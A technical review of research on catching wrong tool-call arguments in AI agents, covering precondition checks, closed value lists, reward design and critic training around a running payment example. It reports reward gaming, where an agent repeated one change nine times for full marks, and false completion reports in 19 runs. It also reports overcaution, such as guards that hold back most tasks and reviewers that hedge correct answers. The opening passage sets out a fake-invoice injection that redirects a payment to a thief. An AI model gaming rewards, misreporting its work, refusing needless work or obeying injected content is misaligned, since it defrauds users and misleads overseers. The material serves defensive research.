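Even a perfect record can't help when the user has authorised a source that an attacker controls. Suppose she says "Pay the invoice in my inbox", and the thief has sent one that looks just like Daniel's but gives a different account number. The request lets the invoice set the account, so AuthorityFlow could accept it. *ToolFence* has a similar limit, because its instructions allow a recipient from any source the user named for that purpose. Sequeira and colleagues say that Agent-Sentry won't reliably stop a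 convincing fake invoice.

In that case, the guard needs a second source that the thief didn't write, such as the record of Daniel's last payment.

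## Checks against the state of files, records and programs

Software can also check a value against the file, record or program it refers to. Suppose a user asks her agent to delete the folder `old_reports`, and the agent writes `old_report`. The path has a valid format, but a program that checks the disk will find no such folder and can stop the command. Software can also look up a customer number in a database, or check whether an installed program accepts an option. These checks usually take milliseconds and need no language model.

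### Closed lists of allowed values

An invented value can do the most harm when the tool reports no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent searched the database for a station called BOND-1. The station's identifier was S4, so the search found nothing. The agent then reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the bonding station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

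Chethan, who works at Siemens, tested the model Qwen3-32B with 72 ordinary questions about five simulated factories and a warehouse. When the tools accepted any text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), and at most 14 queries returned the right data. When each tool accepted only listed values, such as S1 to S6, the model invented none and all 72 results were correct.

A developer can put such a list in the tool's schema. With Anthropic's strict setting, the model then can't write a value outside the list. Alternatively, a guard can reject BOND-1 and return the valid options, so the agent can try again with S4. Chethan's system builds its lists from the current factory's configuration, so they change when the stations do.

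The experiment used one model, and no site had more than 14 stations. The lists also came with descriptions of what each station does, and Chethan didn't test how much those helped. He expects a plain list would have prevented most of the inventions.

A closed list still allows S3, the riveting station, when the user means S4. If the right value is missing, the list can even cause an error, because the model may pick the nearest one. The list should therefore include a way to decline. The prompts in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how restricted output affects tool choice, allow the answer "None".

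### Checking the workspace before a command runs

A coding agent creates and moves files as it works, so a developer can't list every valid path in advance. The system in *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead works out the preconditions of each tool call and checks whether they are true. The paper defines a tool call as hallucinated if at least one precondition is false just before the call runs.

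For example, an agent working in the folder `/repo` proposes `python reproduce.py`. StateMirror handles this in three steps:

1. It reads the command and derives its preconditions, including that `/repo/reproduce.py` exists.
2. It looks for the file on the disk.
3. If the file is missing, it tells the agent which precondition failed.

StateMirror only reads the real workspace and doesn't run the call in a copy of it. It also reads Python code, so if a script imports the name `DVC` from a package called `dvc`, StateMirror checks that the package exists and contains that name. When it can't determine a value without running the code, it lets the call through.

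Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent from a public dataset and found at least one hallucinated call in 1,931 of them (43.9%). Such calls appeared in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. About 43% of the hallucinated calls involved files or folders, and 42% involved Python packages or names. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps.

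The researchers found these calls by searching for error messages, so the 43.9% leaves out commands that acted on the wrong file without producing an error. The percentage also depends on the mix of runs, since about four fifths of the sampled runs had failed.

They then tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls, of which 1,401 were hallucinated, and compared it with three language models.

| Checker | Hallucinated calls caught | False alarms on other calls | Median time |
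|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72.2% | 5.8% | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54.2% | 38.6% | 14.5 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53.5% | 29.8% | 17.7 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 16.7% | 16.8 seconds |

The language models received a summary of the workspace and couldn't look at the disk. The comparison is therefore better evidence that looking at the disk helps than that language models are poor checkers.

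False alarms are probably less common in daily use than the 5.8% rate suggests. All 2,508 calls came from a search for signs of failure, so even those that weren't hallucinated were unusual. When StateMirror monitored an agent on 385 coding tasks, it gave 50 warnings in 3,829 calls, and 46 of the calls it warned about then failed.

Agents can usually act on the warnings. When the researchers reran the affected tasks and blocked the faulty calls, the agent's first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases. In a separate test on 79 tasks, blocking reduced the agent's working time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way.

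Most of these calls would have failed with an error and the agent could have tried again, so StateMirror mainly saves time. A precondition check prevents damage when a command would cause harm instead of failing, as happened when Gemini CLI overwrote files by moving them to a folder that didn't exist.

### Program options and line numbers

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) applies a similar check to command-line options, which change what a program does. The checker tests whether the shell can parse the command, the program is installed, and its help text lists each option.

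Althoubi tested the checker on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 deliberately broken ones, covering 482 programs. It caught 95.8% of the broken commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two tests alone caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm occurred because the checker failed to find a real option in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two tests, and warning about unknown options.

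The checker can also ignore options with one dash and several letters, which are the most confusing. This cut false alarms to 7.0%. The share of errors caught didn't fall, but it couldn't have, because the test contained no errors in such options. The errors were also artificial, and half were missing programs or broken syntax, which are easy to detect. Althoubi tested the checker on only 42 commands written by a language model, all of them valid, so the study can't show how many real errors it would catch.

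A second experiment in the same paper shows that some ways of writing an argument are much easier to check than others. A coding agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the text to replace. If someone adds a line near the top of the file before the edit runs, "replace lines 40 to 52" now refers to the wrong lines. In tests based on 640 edits, line-number edits silently damaged the file 99.1% of the time after such shifts. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never changed the wrong place, because they failed with an error when the text didn't match.

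The quoted text works as a cross-check, like a payee's name next to an account number. But exact quotes often fail to match when the file has changed, even if only in spacing. Althoubi's compromise, Robust-Apply, accepts a close match only if it is clearly better than the next best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the edits to changed files, compared with 98% for a looser method.

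### Checklists written from the documentation

Some wrong values don't refer to anything a program can look up, but they still conflict with a tool's documentation. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a hotel with a gym and no pool. The agent passes `"-pool"` as a preference, expecting the minus sign to exclude hotels with pools. The booking tool doesn't support this, but it accepts the text and returns no error.

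In RubricRefine, a language model first writes a checklist from the user's instruction and the tools' documentation. The checklist covers which tools to use, the form of each call, where each value should come from and the form of the final answer. The agent then writes a short program that makes all the tool calls. The model scores the program against the checklist from 1 to 10 and explains each failure, and the agent revises the program. This repeats for up to five rounds, and only the best version runs, once. In the hotel example, the revised program requests hotels with a gym, then filters out those with pools.

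The researchers tested seven models on tasks that combine several tools, such as planning a trip.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 62% |
| The model criticises its own program freely | 64% |
| The model runs its program and revises it | 74% |
| The model uses the same checklist for every task | 78% |
| RubricRefine | 86% |

Running the program helped less than RubricRefine because the model revised its work only after an error, and a call like the one with `"-pool"` doesn't cause an error. The newest commercial model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 74% to 88%. These rates measure whole tasks, so they are also affected by errors other than wrong arguments.

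RubricRefine made no clear difference on tasks that mostly needed a single call. Paying Daniel is more like those tasks than like planning a trip.

RubricRefine also depends on accurate documentation. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with meaningless ones, GPT-4o succeeded on 60.0% of tasks without RubricRefine and 42.1% with it. The checklist included the false names, so the model changed correct calls to match them. LeVine and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this failure by first comparing the documentation with the tool's code, but they didn't test this.

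### Calls that change on the way to the program

Even a correct call can have the wrong effect if other software changes it before it runs. The Windows drive deletions were extreme cases, but a small example is enough to show how this happens. Suppose an agent on Linux adds Daniel's $30 to a list of debts with the first command below. Another program then wraps the command in double quotes and hands it to a second shell:

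```
echo 'Daniel: $30' >> debts.txt
bash -c "echo 'Daniel: $30' >> debts.txt"
```

The first command writes "Daniel: $30" and the second normally writes "Daniel: 0", both without an error. Inside double quotes, the shell replaces `$3` with the value of a variable, which is usually empty. The agent's single quotes would normally prevent this, but not inside the outer double quotes.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such an extra shell by running the same commands with and without it on 56 tasks, most of which involved awkward text. With the extra shell, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 94.6% to 30.4%, and the rates of all eight models tested fell by 55 to 73 percentage points. The researchers chose difficult text and deliberately left out the protection that careful software would add, so these aren't everyday error rates.

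When told about the extra shell, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote different commands and succeeded 91.1% of the time. But only 55.4% of those commands worked without the extra shell, so the right command depends on which route it will take. Correct escaping, which marks special characters so that a shell does not interpret them, removed the damage completely, as did putting the command in a script file.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 47,828 commands that Claude Code and Codex had run during real work for six developers on Windows. Instead of running the commands again, the researchers sent each one along its original route to a program that recorded what arrived, then checked whether it meant the same as what the agent had written.

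| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost quotation marks | `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)` |
| Expanded variable | `%PATH%` becomes a list of folders |
| Cut text | Only the first line of a longer command arrives |
| Split argument | A value that contains a space arrives as two values |

Of 11,982 commands with risky content, such as code, backslashes or long text, 1,199 (10.0%) changed in transit. These made up about 2.5% of all commands. The rate was 12.0% for risky commands sent through Claude Code's Bash tool. When that tool merged pairs of backslashes, the altered command ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time.

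Most of the problem was on Windows. On Linux, more than 165,000 commands reached the shell unchanged because the agents passed them to it directly. Some other agents type commands into a terminal as a person would, where an exclamation mark or a tab could change the command.

In another test on Windows, 13 models had to save code with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the saved message was right in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had finished the task.

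Telling the agents what had changed didn't significantly help them. The researchers' repair tool, INTACT, was more effective. It sends the command in a form, such as a file, that the programs along the way don't reinterpret, and rejects commands it can't deliver intact. When the researchers replayed 173 failed test runs that contained a changed call, INTACT fixed 137 (79.2%).

A guard that reads only the agent's text can't detect these changes. Either the guard has to check what the final program will receive, or the developer has to make sure nothing alters the command after the check.

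### Wrong values that exist

Suppose the disk has two folders, `old_reports` and `reports_old`. The user asks the agent to delete `old_reports`, but the agent puts `reports_old` in the delete command. Every check of this kind passes, because the folder exists, the command accepts its options, and the path reaches the program unchanged. If the agent then emails the wrong colleague about the deletion, the address will also pass, because that colleague is in the address book.

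| Agent's value | Correct value | Does the agent's value exist? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old_report` | `old_reports` | No | Stopped |
| `reports_old` | `old_reports` | Yes | Passed |
| BOND-1 | S4 | No | Stopped |
| S3 | S4 | Yes | Passed |
| Daniel Reed | Daniel Reyes | Yes | Passed |

A more precise lookup can catch some of these errors. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a user chooses a museum and the agent calls the right tool to get details about it. The tool needs Q123456, the museum's identifier in the public database Wikidata, but the agent gives `museum_001`, the museum's identifier in another system. A check against all known identifiers would accept `museum_001`, but a check against only Wikidata identifiers would reject it.

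That doesn't help when the wrong value is the right kind of value. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks in which the agent had to pick the right person, file, meeting or customer. No model chose a wrong tool. But with the four methods that always or almost always acted without asking, the agents acted on the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. In one case, an agent should have rescheduled a launch event but moved an internal meeting about the launch.

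Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested two guards that hold back an action when the target is uncertain. In principle, the simpler one lets the agent act only if

*s*₁ ≥ τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ ≥ δ

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the two likeliest targets, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and δ is the smallest acceptable lead. In the experiment, a language model made this judgement from written instructions instead of calculated scores.

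Neither guard allowed any action on a wrong target, but the simpler one completed only 31.7% of tasks and the stricter one 26.0%, compared with about 74% for agents that acted directly. Only about 8% of the tasks required asking the user, yet the simpler guard held back in 68.3% of runs. In most of those, the agent could have worked out the right target from the information it had. The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task had one plausible target.

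Before the agent deletes `reports_old`, a guard could use the lookup to show the user that the folder contains 214 files, that someone changed one of them this morning, and that there is another folder called `old_reports`. None of these studies tested such a message, but it would give her more information than the path alone.

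## Training agents to check their own arguments

Besides adding a guard, which leaves the agent unchanged, developers can train the agent's language model. They could train it to fill in arguments correctly, so that there are fewer errors to catch, to judge whether a proposed call is right, or to respond well when it has doubts, such as by correcting a value, asking the user or stopping. A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. For example, it might notice that an account number is wrong but replace it with another wrong one.

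Most of the studies below use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, software scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

### Rewards for correct arguments

Software can compute a reward by comparing the agent's call with a gold call. In the simplest version, which *SpaceTools* (2025) describes, the reward is 1 if the format, the tool name and all the arguments match, and 0 otherwise.

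Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit instead. For a task that needs one call, their formula amounts to this:

```
match  = tool name (0 or 1) + parameter names (0 to 1) + number of correct values
reward = 6 × match / (2 + number of arguments) − 3
```

The reward ranges from −3 to 3, with a separate point for the output format. The `transfer_money` call has four arguments, so each wrong value lowers the reward by 1 point.

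Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *MATCH* that a call to the wrong tool can earn points for arguments that happen to match. Their scoring gives 0.4 for the right tool. It adds 0.3 for the right parameter names, but only if the tool is right, and the last 0.3 only if every value is right as well.

The table applies the three rewards to the payment to Daniel. For the last row, we assume that the tool for requesting money takes the same four arguments.

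| Call | All or nothing | Qian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 to Daniel Reyes | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| $300 to Daniel Reyes | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| $30 to the thief's account | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| $30 to Daniel Reed, at his own account | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Requesting $30 instead of sending it | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With partial credit, the agent loses no more reward for paying the thief than for getting the currency wrong. One wrong value lowers the reward by 6/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of arguments in the call, so the penalty shrinks as calls get longer and is less than half a point with 11 arguments.

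How much this matters depends on the agent's other attempts. Both studies use a training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same request:

advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the agent pays Daniel correctly in one attempt, pays the thief in another, and pointlessly searches the address book again in two others.

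| Attempt | Partial credit | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Daniel | 3 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Pays the thief | 2 | **0.81** | 0 | −0.58 |
| Searches again (twice) | −3 | −0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |

Here, partial credit makes the payment to the thief more likely, because the payment scores higher than searching again. The problem fades as the model stops making cruder errors. If the other three attempts are all correct, the payment to the thief gets an advantage of −1.73 under both rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between its reward and theirs.

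All-or-nothing rewards have a different weakness. The model learns nothing from a hard request if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get 0. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of the three rewards, using the same 4,000 examples and the same method of choosing which ones to practise on.

| Reward | BFCL v3 | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 62.5% |
| All or nothing | 57.4% | 64.8% |
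| Partial credit, as in Qian and colleagues | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Partial credit with gates | 62.9% | 72.2% |

These scores cover more than arguments, including whether the model recognises that no tool fits. Rewarding correct values helped overall, since removing that part of the reward lowered the API-Bank score to 69.5%. But giving values more weight didn't help. Making them 60% of the reward produced the lowest score of the seven weightings tested, at 69.3%.

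None of these rewards penalizes a wrong recipient more than a wrong currency. A developer could change that by giving no credit when the recipient, account or amount is wrong, and partial credit when only other arguments are wrong.

### A reward that forgives three errors

In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on simulated copies of Jira and Confluence, two Atlassian products for tracking work and sharing documents. In the most complex task, the agent creates a sub-task in Jira and a page in Confluence.

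The agent earns 0.10 for each of nine correct arguments and up to 0.45 more in bonuses, for example for reading the parent page before creating a new one under it. It loses points for errors such as creating something twice. The arguments and bonuses add up to at most 1.35, but the reward is capped at 1. An agent that earned every bonus could therefore get three arguments wrong and still receive the full reward (1.05, capped at 1), provided the wrong values didn't trigger a penalty or make it miss a bonus.

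Training raised the average reward from 0.92 to 1.00 on this task and from 0.35 to 1.00 on creating a Confluence page. Before training, the model often left out required fields or put values in the wrong place. But each type of task had only 6 to 12 prompts, and the researchers tested the model on the same prompts it had trained on, so it may have learned the answers to those particular prompts.

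One reward in the study also failed visibly. The agent got 0.25 for every tool call when moving a ticket to a new status, so in one run it made the same change nine times and received full marks. The checking program also had an argument error. It expected the new status as a number although the tool's schema required text, so a model that followed the schema was denied a bonus.

Rewarding longer reasoning does not replace rewarding correct argument values. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for length, Qwen2.5-1.5B's BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 53.0% to 48.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B's hardly changed.

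### Learning to judge each action

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained one model to judge each action before it runs, and another to act on the judgements. They call the first model the critic. The training has four steps:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts 500 customer-service tasks from τ-bench's retail section five times each, which gives 2,500 runs.
2. A team of language-model agents examines every action in those runs and writes a short rationale and a label. An action is valid only if it contains no unsupported information, breaks no rule and uses a suitable tool.
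3. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, learns to produce the rationale and the label. This is the critic.
4. Qwen3-32B repeats the tasks while the critic checks each action and sends back any it rejects. A second small model, the new agent, learns from the runs that succeed.

The labelling agents in the second step can see information such as the correct sequence of actions. The critic sees only what the agent had at that moment, because this extra information is not available in real use. The critic therefore learns from better labels than it could have produced itself.

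The $300 payment would count as unsupported information, a category that covers both invented facts and arguments that don't fit the context. The results therefore don't measure wrong arguments separately.

The fairest comparison is with a model that learned from successful runs without any critiques. The table gives results on about 115 retail tasks.

| Model and training | Success in one attempt | Success in all of four attempts |
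|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Successful runs only | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| CAST | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| CAST, with the critic checking | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| Successful runs only | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| CAST | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| CAST, with the critic checking | 29.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement came from practice on successful runs. The critiques raised the smaller model's four-attempt score by 4.3 points (about five tasks) and the larger model's by 2.6 points (about three tasks). Having the critic check the trained agent's actions made the agent's results less consistent.

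The skill also didn't transfer reliably. On airline tasks, which weren't part of the training, the smaller model's success rate fell from 32.5% to 19.0% without the critic and to 27.5% with it. The larger model improved on those tasks with the critic, from 13.5% to 20.5%. Results were mixed on the telecom and telehealth sets, which contain only 18 and 20 tasks.

The trained critic is the more encouraging result because it raised far fewer false alarms than an untrained one. The shares that Saeidi and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly objected to 66% of correct actions when they prompted it to act as the critic. The smaller trained critic objected to 18% and the larger to 15%, and both caught a similar share of the faulty actions.

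This affected Qwen3-32B, the agent that all these critics checked. Averaged over the test areas, it succeeded in all four attempts at a task 11.5% of the time without a critic, 6.0% with GPT-4.1 and 19.5% with the larger trained critic. Its single-attempt success rate didn't improve, so the critic mainly made the agent more consistent.

Even a 15% false alarm rate is high for everyday use, since an agent that takes 20 correct actions in a conversation would face about three needless objections. All the trained agents also failed most retail tasks. It is unclear whether the method would help a current commercial model, which makes fewer and subtler errors.

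### Training on deliberately altered calls

CAST depends on language models to label the errors. Developers can avoid this by changing values in correct calls, so they know exactly which value is wrong.

*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) does this with arguments. It keeps the tool's name and swaps in bad arguments, such as an empty string, a number out of range or an unknown parameter. The tool then returns an error, and the training example continues with an explanation of the mistake and the correct call. This teaches a model to recover from errors that the tool reports, but the $300 payment wouldn't produce an error.

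*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) has a language model insert an error from a list into a correct tool call, and uses the result as an example of what to avoid.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) makes subtler changes by replacing a value with another from a pool of values for the same parameter, so one person's name might replace another's. It also creates wrong calls without editing them, by swapping the user's request for a different one that needs the same tool. Both methods can produce wrong-argument calls that pass a format check, but *AutoDataBench* uses them to deliberately damage a pool of training data, not to teach a model to detect errors.

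*GNNVerifier* (2026) trains a checker on altered plans. It often replaces a tool with a similar one because those substitutions are the hardest to notice. Most of the altered plans contain only a few changes because real plans often fail for one main reason. Both choices would also suit altering arguments, although *GNNVerifier* changes only tools and steps.

*CRITICTOOL* (2025) is the closest benchmark for testing whether agents can check their own arguments. The model must judge whether a given tool call is faulty, then classify and correct any error, with separate scores for the tool and the arguments.

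None of these studies trains an agent on subtle, schema-valid wrong arguments and then measures both how many new ones it catches before the call runs and how many correct calls it leaves alone. CAST comes closest on training and *CRITICTOOL* on testing.

### Finding an error and fixing it

An agent needs to notice its errors and respond to them correctly. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in ten command-line agents. They identified when an agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point, and ran the task's official tests on it. They could then compare the true result with what the agent's own checks had found.

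The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs, but they detected only 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. Multiplying these averages suggests that they fixed about three in ten of their wrong solutions. An agent that reported an error was right 92.7% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models to check their solutions better. Each student model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over, checked the solution and repaired it if necessary. The student learned only from the part GLM-5.2 wrote. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained each student to copy GLM-5.2's complete runs.

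| Success rate | Before training | Copying complete runs | Learning from the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The takeover method probably works better because the student practises on the kinds of errors it makes itself. With everything else unchanged, the 9B model reached 33.3% when the student wrote the first part of each run and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 wrote that part too.

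Better checking explains only part of the gains. On average, the students' first solutions also improved by 5.5 points, and the improvement from the first solution to the last grew by 7.2 points.

Checks like these run after the work is done, which is too late for a payment.

Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to judge evidence before using it. The agent uses web searches to answer questions about pictures, and marks each search result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is given the correct answer and judges the same results, and the agent gets a higher reward when its judgement matches GPT-5's. On the main test, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 56.4% for an earlier training method, and the agent searched less often.

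In one failed version, the researchers rewarded good search queries without discouraging unnecessary searches, and the agent searched on 97.6% of the questions. They also found that when they added the parts of the reward together, models could collect partial credit for good searches while giving a wrong answer. So they multiplied the parts instead, which means an agent that answers wrongly gets no credit for its searches.

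### Learning to ask

Asking the user is often the right response to doubt, but a reward based on gold calls can train an agent not to ask. Suppose the address book holds two Daniels, Reyes and Reed, and the gold call pays Reyes. Under the partial-credit formula from Qian and colleagues, an agent that guesses scores 3 if it picks Reyes and 1 if it picks Reed, an average of 2. An agent that asks which Daniel the user means has made no call, so it scores −3. With an all-or-nothing reward, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 0.

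The training data has to include requests that the agent should answer with a clarifying question. Liu and colleagues train only on examples that need a tool call, so their agent can't get any reward for asking one.

Models sometimes ask for missing details instead of inventing them. Qian and colleagues describe a trained Qwen2.5-3B that was asked for a cinema ticket in San Jose at 11 p.m. It noticed that the user hadn't named a film, and asked for the title and date. They believe this behaviour emerged without explicit training, but a single example doesn't show how often it happens.

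Developers can also use instructions alone to get an agent to ask for missing information. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompt one copy of Qwen3-8B to plan the task and request whatever is missing. Another copy checks whether the arguments were consistent, but only after the tool has run.

### Self-checks that didn't help

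Adding a self-check can make results worse. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, provide an unusually full record of checks that failed. Without training any model, their system automatically tries changes to the software around an agent, including new self-checks, and keeps those that improve the agent's results. The table lists some of the checks it tried on two memory tests, AMA-Bench and LoCoMo, and on Terminal-Bench's programming tasks.

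| Self-check | When it acts | Result | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each note with its source (AMA-Bench) | Before the agent relies on the note | Changed 17 of 18 notes | Yes |
| Compare every answer with the original records (AMA-Bench) | After the answer | 5 answers repaired, 9 broken | No |
| The same, for questions about counts and states only (AMA-Bench) | After the answer | 6 repaired, 4 broken | No |
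| Review every answer (LoCoMo) | After the answer | 2 improved, 6 made worse | No |
| Check more of the claims in each answer (LoCoMo) | After the answer | 0 improved, 3 made worse | No |
| Have the agent write and grade its own tests (Terminal-Bench) | Before an edit | No gain, 1.3 times the cost | No |
| Have a second model review the work (Terminal-Bench) | After the work | No gain and a new failure, 2.1 times the cost | No |

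Review made six LoCoMo answers worse, and in three of those cases the reviewer replaced a correct answer with a hedge. The equivalent in payments would be an agent that has the right account number but refuses to use it.

The checks that survived mostly act early and compare something specific with recorded evidence. When Parashar and colleagues switched off these checks on LoCoMo, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. But the self-graded tests on Terminal-Bench showed that acting early isn't enough by itself.

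With counts this small, the difference between 5 repairs and 9 breakages could easily be chance. One result also favors the rejected answer checks. On LoCoMo, a complete system scored 82.2% with both of them and 80.3% without them. Parashar and colleagues trust the answer-by-answer comparison more, because the score of a complete run also depends on everything else in the system. The memory tests also used fairly weak models (GPT-4o-mini for AMA-Bench and Claude Haiku 4.5 for LoCoMo), while the Terminal-Bench checks used Claude Sonnet 5.

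The selective AMA-Bench check is a useful hint for training. It was instructed to keep the draft answer unless the original record contradicted it, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

### An illustrative training set for the $30 payment

The following training set is an untested illustration. Each example contains a context, a proposed call and the right response. In the first four rows, the address book has one Daniel, whose account number is 20417736.

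| Context | Proposed payment | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him" | $30 to 20417736 | Run it |
| The same | **$300** to 20417736 | Correct to $30 |
| The same | $30 to 204177**63** | Correct to 20417736 |
| The same | **$30,000** to 20417736 | Correct to $30 |
| The user adds: "Make it $300, he paid my train fare too" | $300 to 20417736 | Run it |
| The same | **$30** to 20417736 | Correct to $300 |
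| The address book has two Daniels | $30 to Daniel Reyes | Ask which one |
| The same | $30 to Daniel Reed | Ask which one |
| An email gives a new account number for Daniel | $30 to **88350912** | Stop and tell the user |
| The user adds: "I phoned him, the new account is right" | $30 to 88350912 | Run it |
| The same | $30 to **20417736** | Correct to 88350912 |

The set includes obvious changes, such as an amount of $30,000, and subtle ones, such as two swapped digits. Obvious changes are easy to learn from, but a model trained only on them might never learn to compare the digits.

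The rows in which the user changes her mind are essential. A $300 payment is wrong in the second row and right in the fifth, although the calls are identical. Likewise, account 88350912 is a thief's in one row and Daniel's real account in the next. The model therefore can't succeed by learning that large amounts or unfamiliar accounts are bad, and has to compare each call with what the user wants now.

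The developer also has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of failure. Suppose the penalty is 20 points for a missed error and 1 point for a false alarm. If the model estimates that a call has a probability *p* of being wrong, it does best to object whenever 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 5%). If the penalties are equal, it should object only when *p* is above 50%.

These penalties assume that errors are as common in training as in use. If half the training calls are wrong but only 1 in 100 is wrong in use, the model will learn to expect far too many errors. To correct for this, the developer can multiply each penalty by how common that kind of call is in use, divided by how common it is in training:

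- Missed error: 20 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.4
- False alarm: 1 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

Training on this set should penalize a false alarm about five times as much as a missed error, even though a missed error does 20 times as much harm.

With GRPO, these penalties might have no effect. If the attempts at one example receive only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between those rewards, as it did for the payment to the thief. Sathish and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, so the penalties would keep their size.

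### How the training could go wrong

A model might learn to recognise artificial edits instead of wrong arguments. In the table above, 20417763 and $30,000 appear only as errors, so a model could memorise them as bad values. A full training set would need other users who really pay $30,000 and other payees whose account number is 20417763.

Developers can test whether their edits have left traces by giving a model the proposed calls without context and checking whether it can tell altered calls from correct ones more often than chance. Swapping the requests instead, as *AutoDataBench* does, leaves no traces in the call itself. Real errors by the same agent are better still, given how much Luo and colleagues' student models gained from practising on their own errors.

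A model might also learn to object to everything. GPT-4.1's objections to correct actions and the agent that searched for nearly every question are both versions of this problem. The CAST agents ignored the critic's feedback about half as often as untrained agents did, which helps when the critic is right but leads to more needless changes when the critic is wrong.

Training can also make a model too ready to accept an argument. *TIM-PRM* (2025), which trains a checker for reasoning about images, reports that such checkers drift into "lazy agreement" because most of the steps they learn from are correct. It counters this by giving incorrect steps extra weight during training. A developer who penalizes false alarms heavily, as in the calculation above, risks the same drift.

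Testing a checker only on correct examples does not show whether it is too lenient. The checker in *EnterpriseSynth* (2026), which generates training data for agents, accepted all 45 correct runs. On deliberately corrupted runs, it caught only 57% to 80% of the errors at first, and 98% after the researchers fixed the gaps.

The hardest risk to remove is that the checker makes the same error it is supposed to catch. If a language model labels the training data and misreads "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him", the checker will learn the misreading. Deliberately editing the arguments avoids this, because the developer knows which value changed. But these edits don't help once the agent is in use and the same model writes and checks the call. The training examples should therefore also teach the model to look up Daniel's entry in the address book before it judges an account number from an email.
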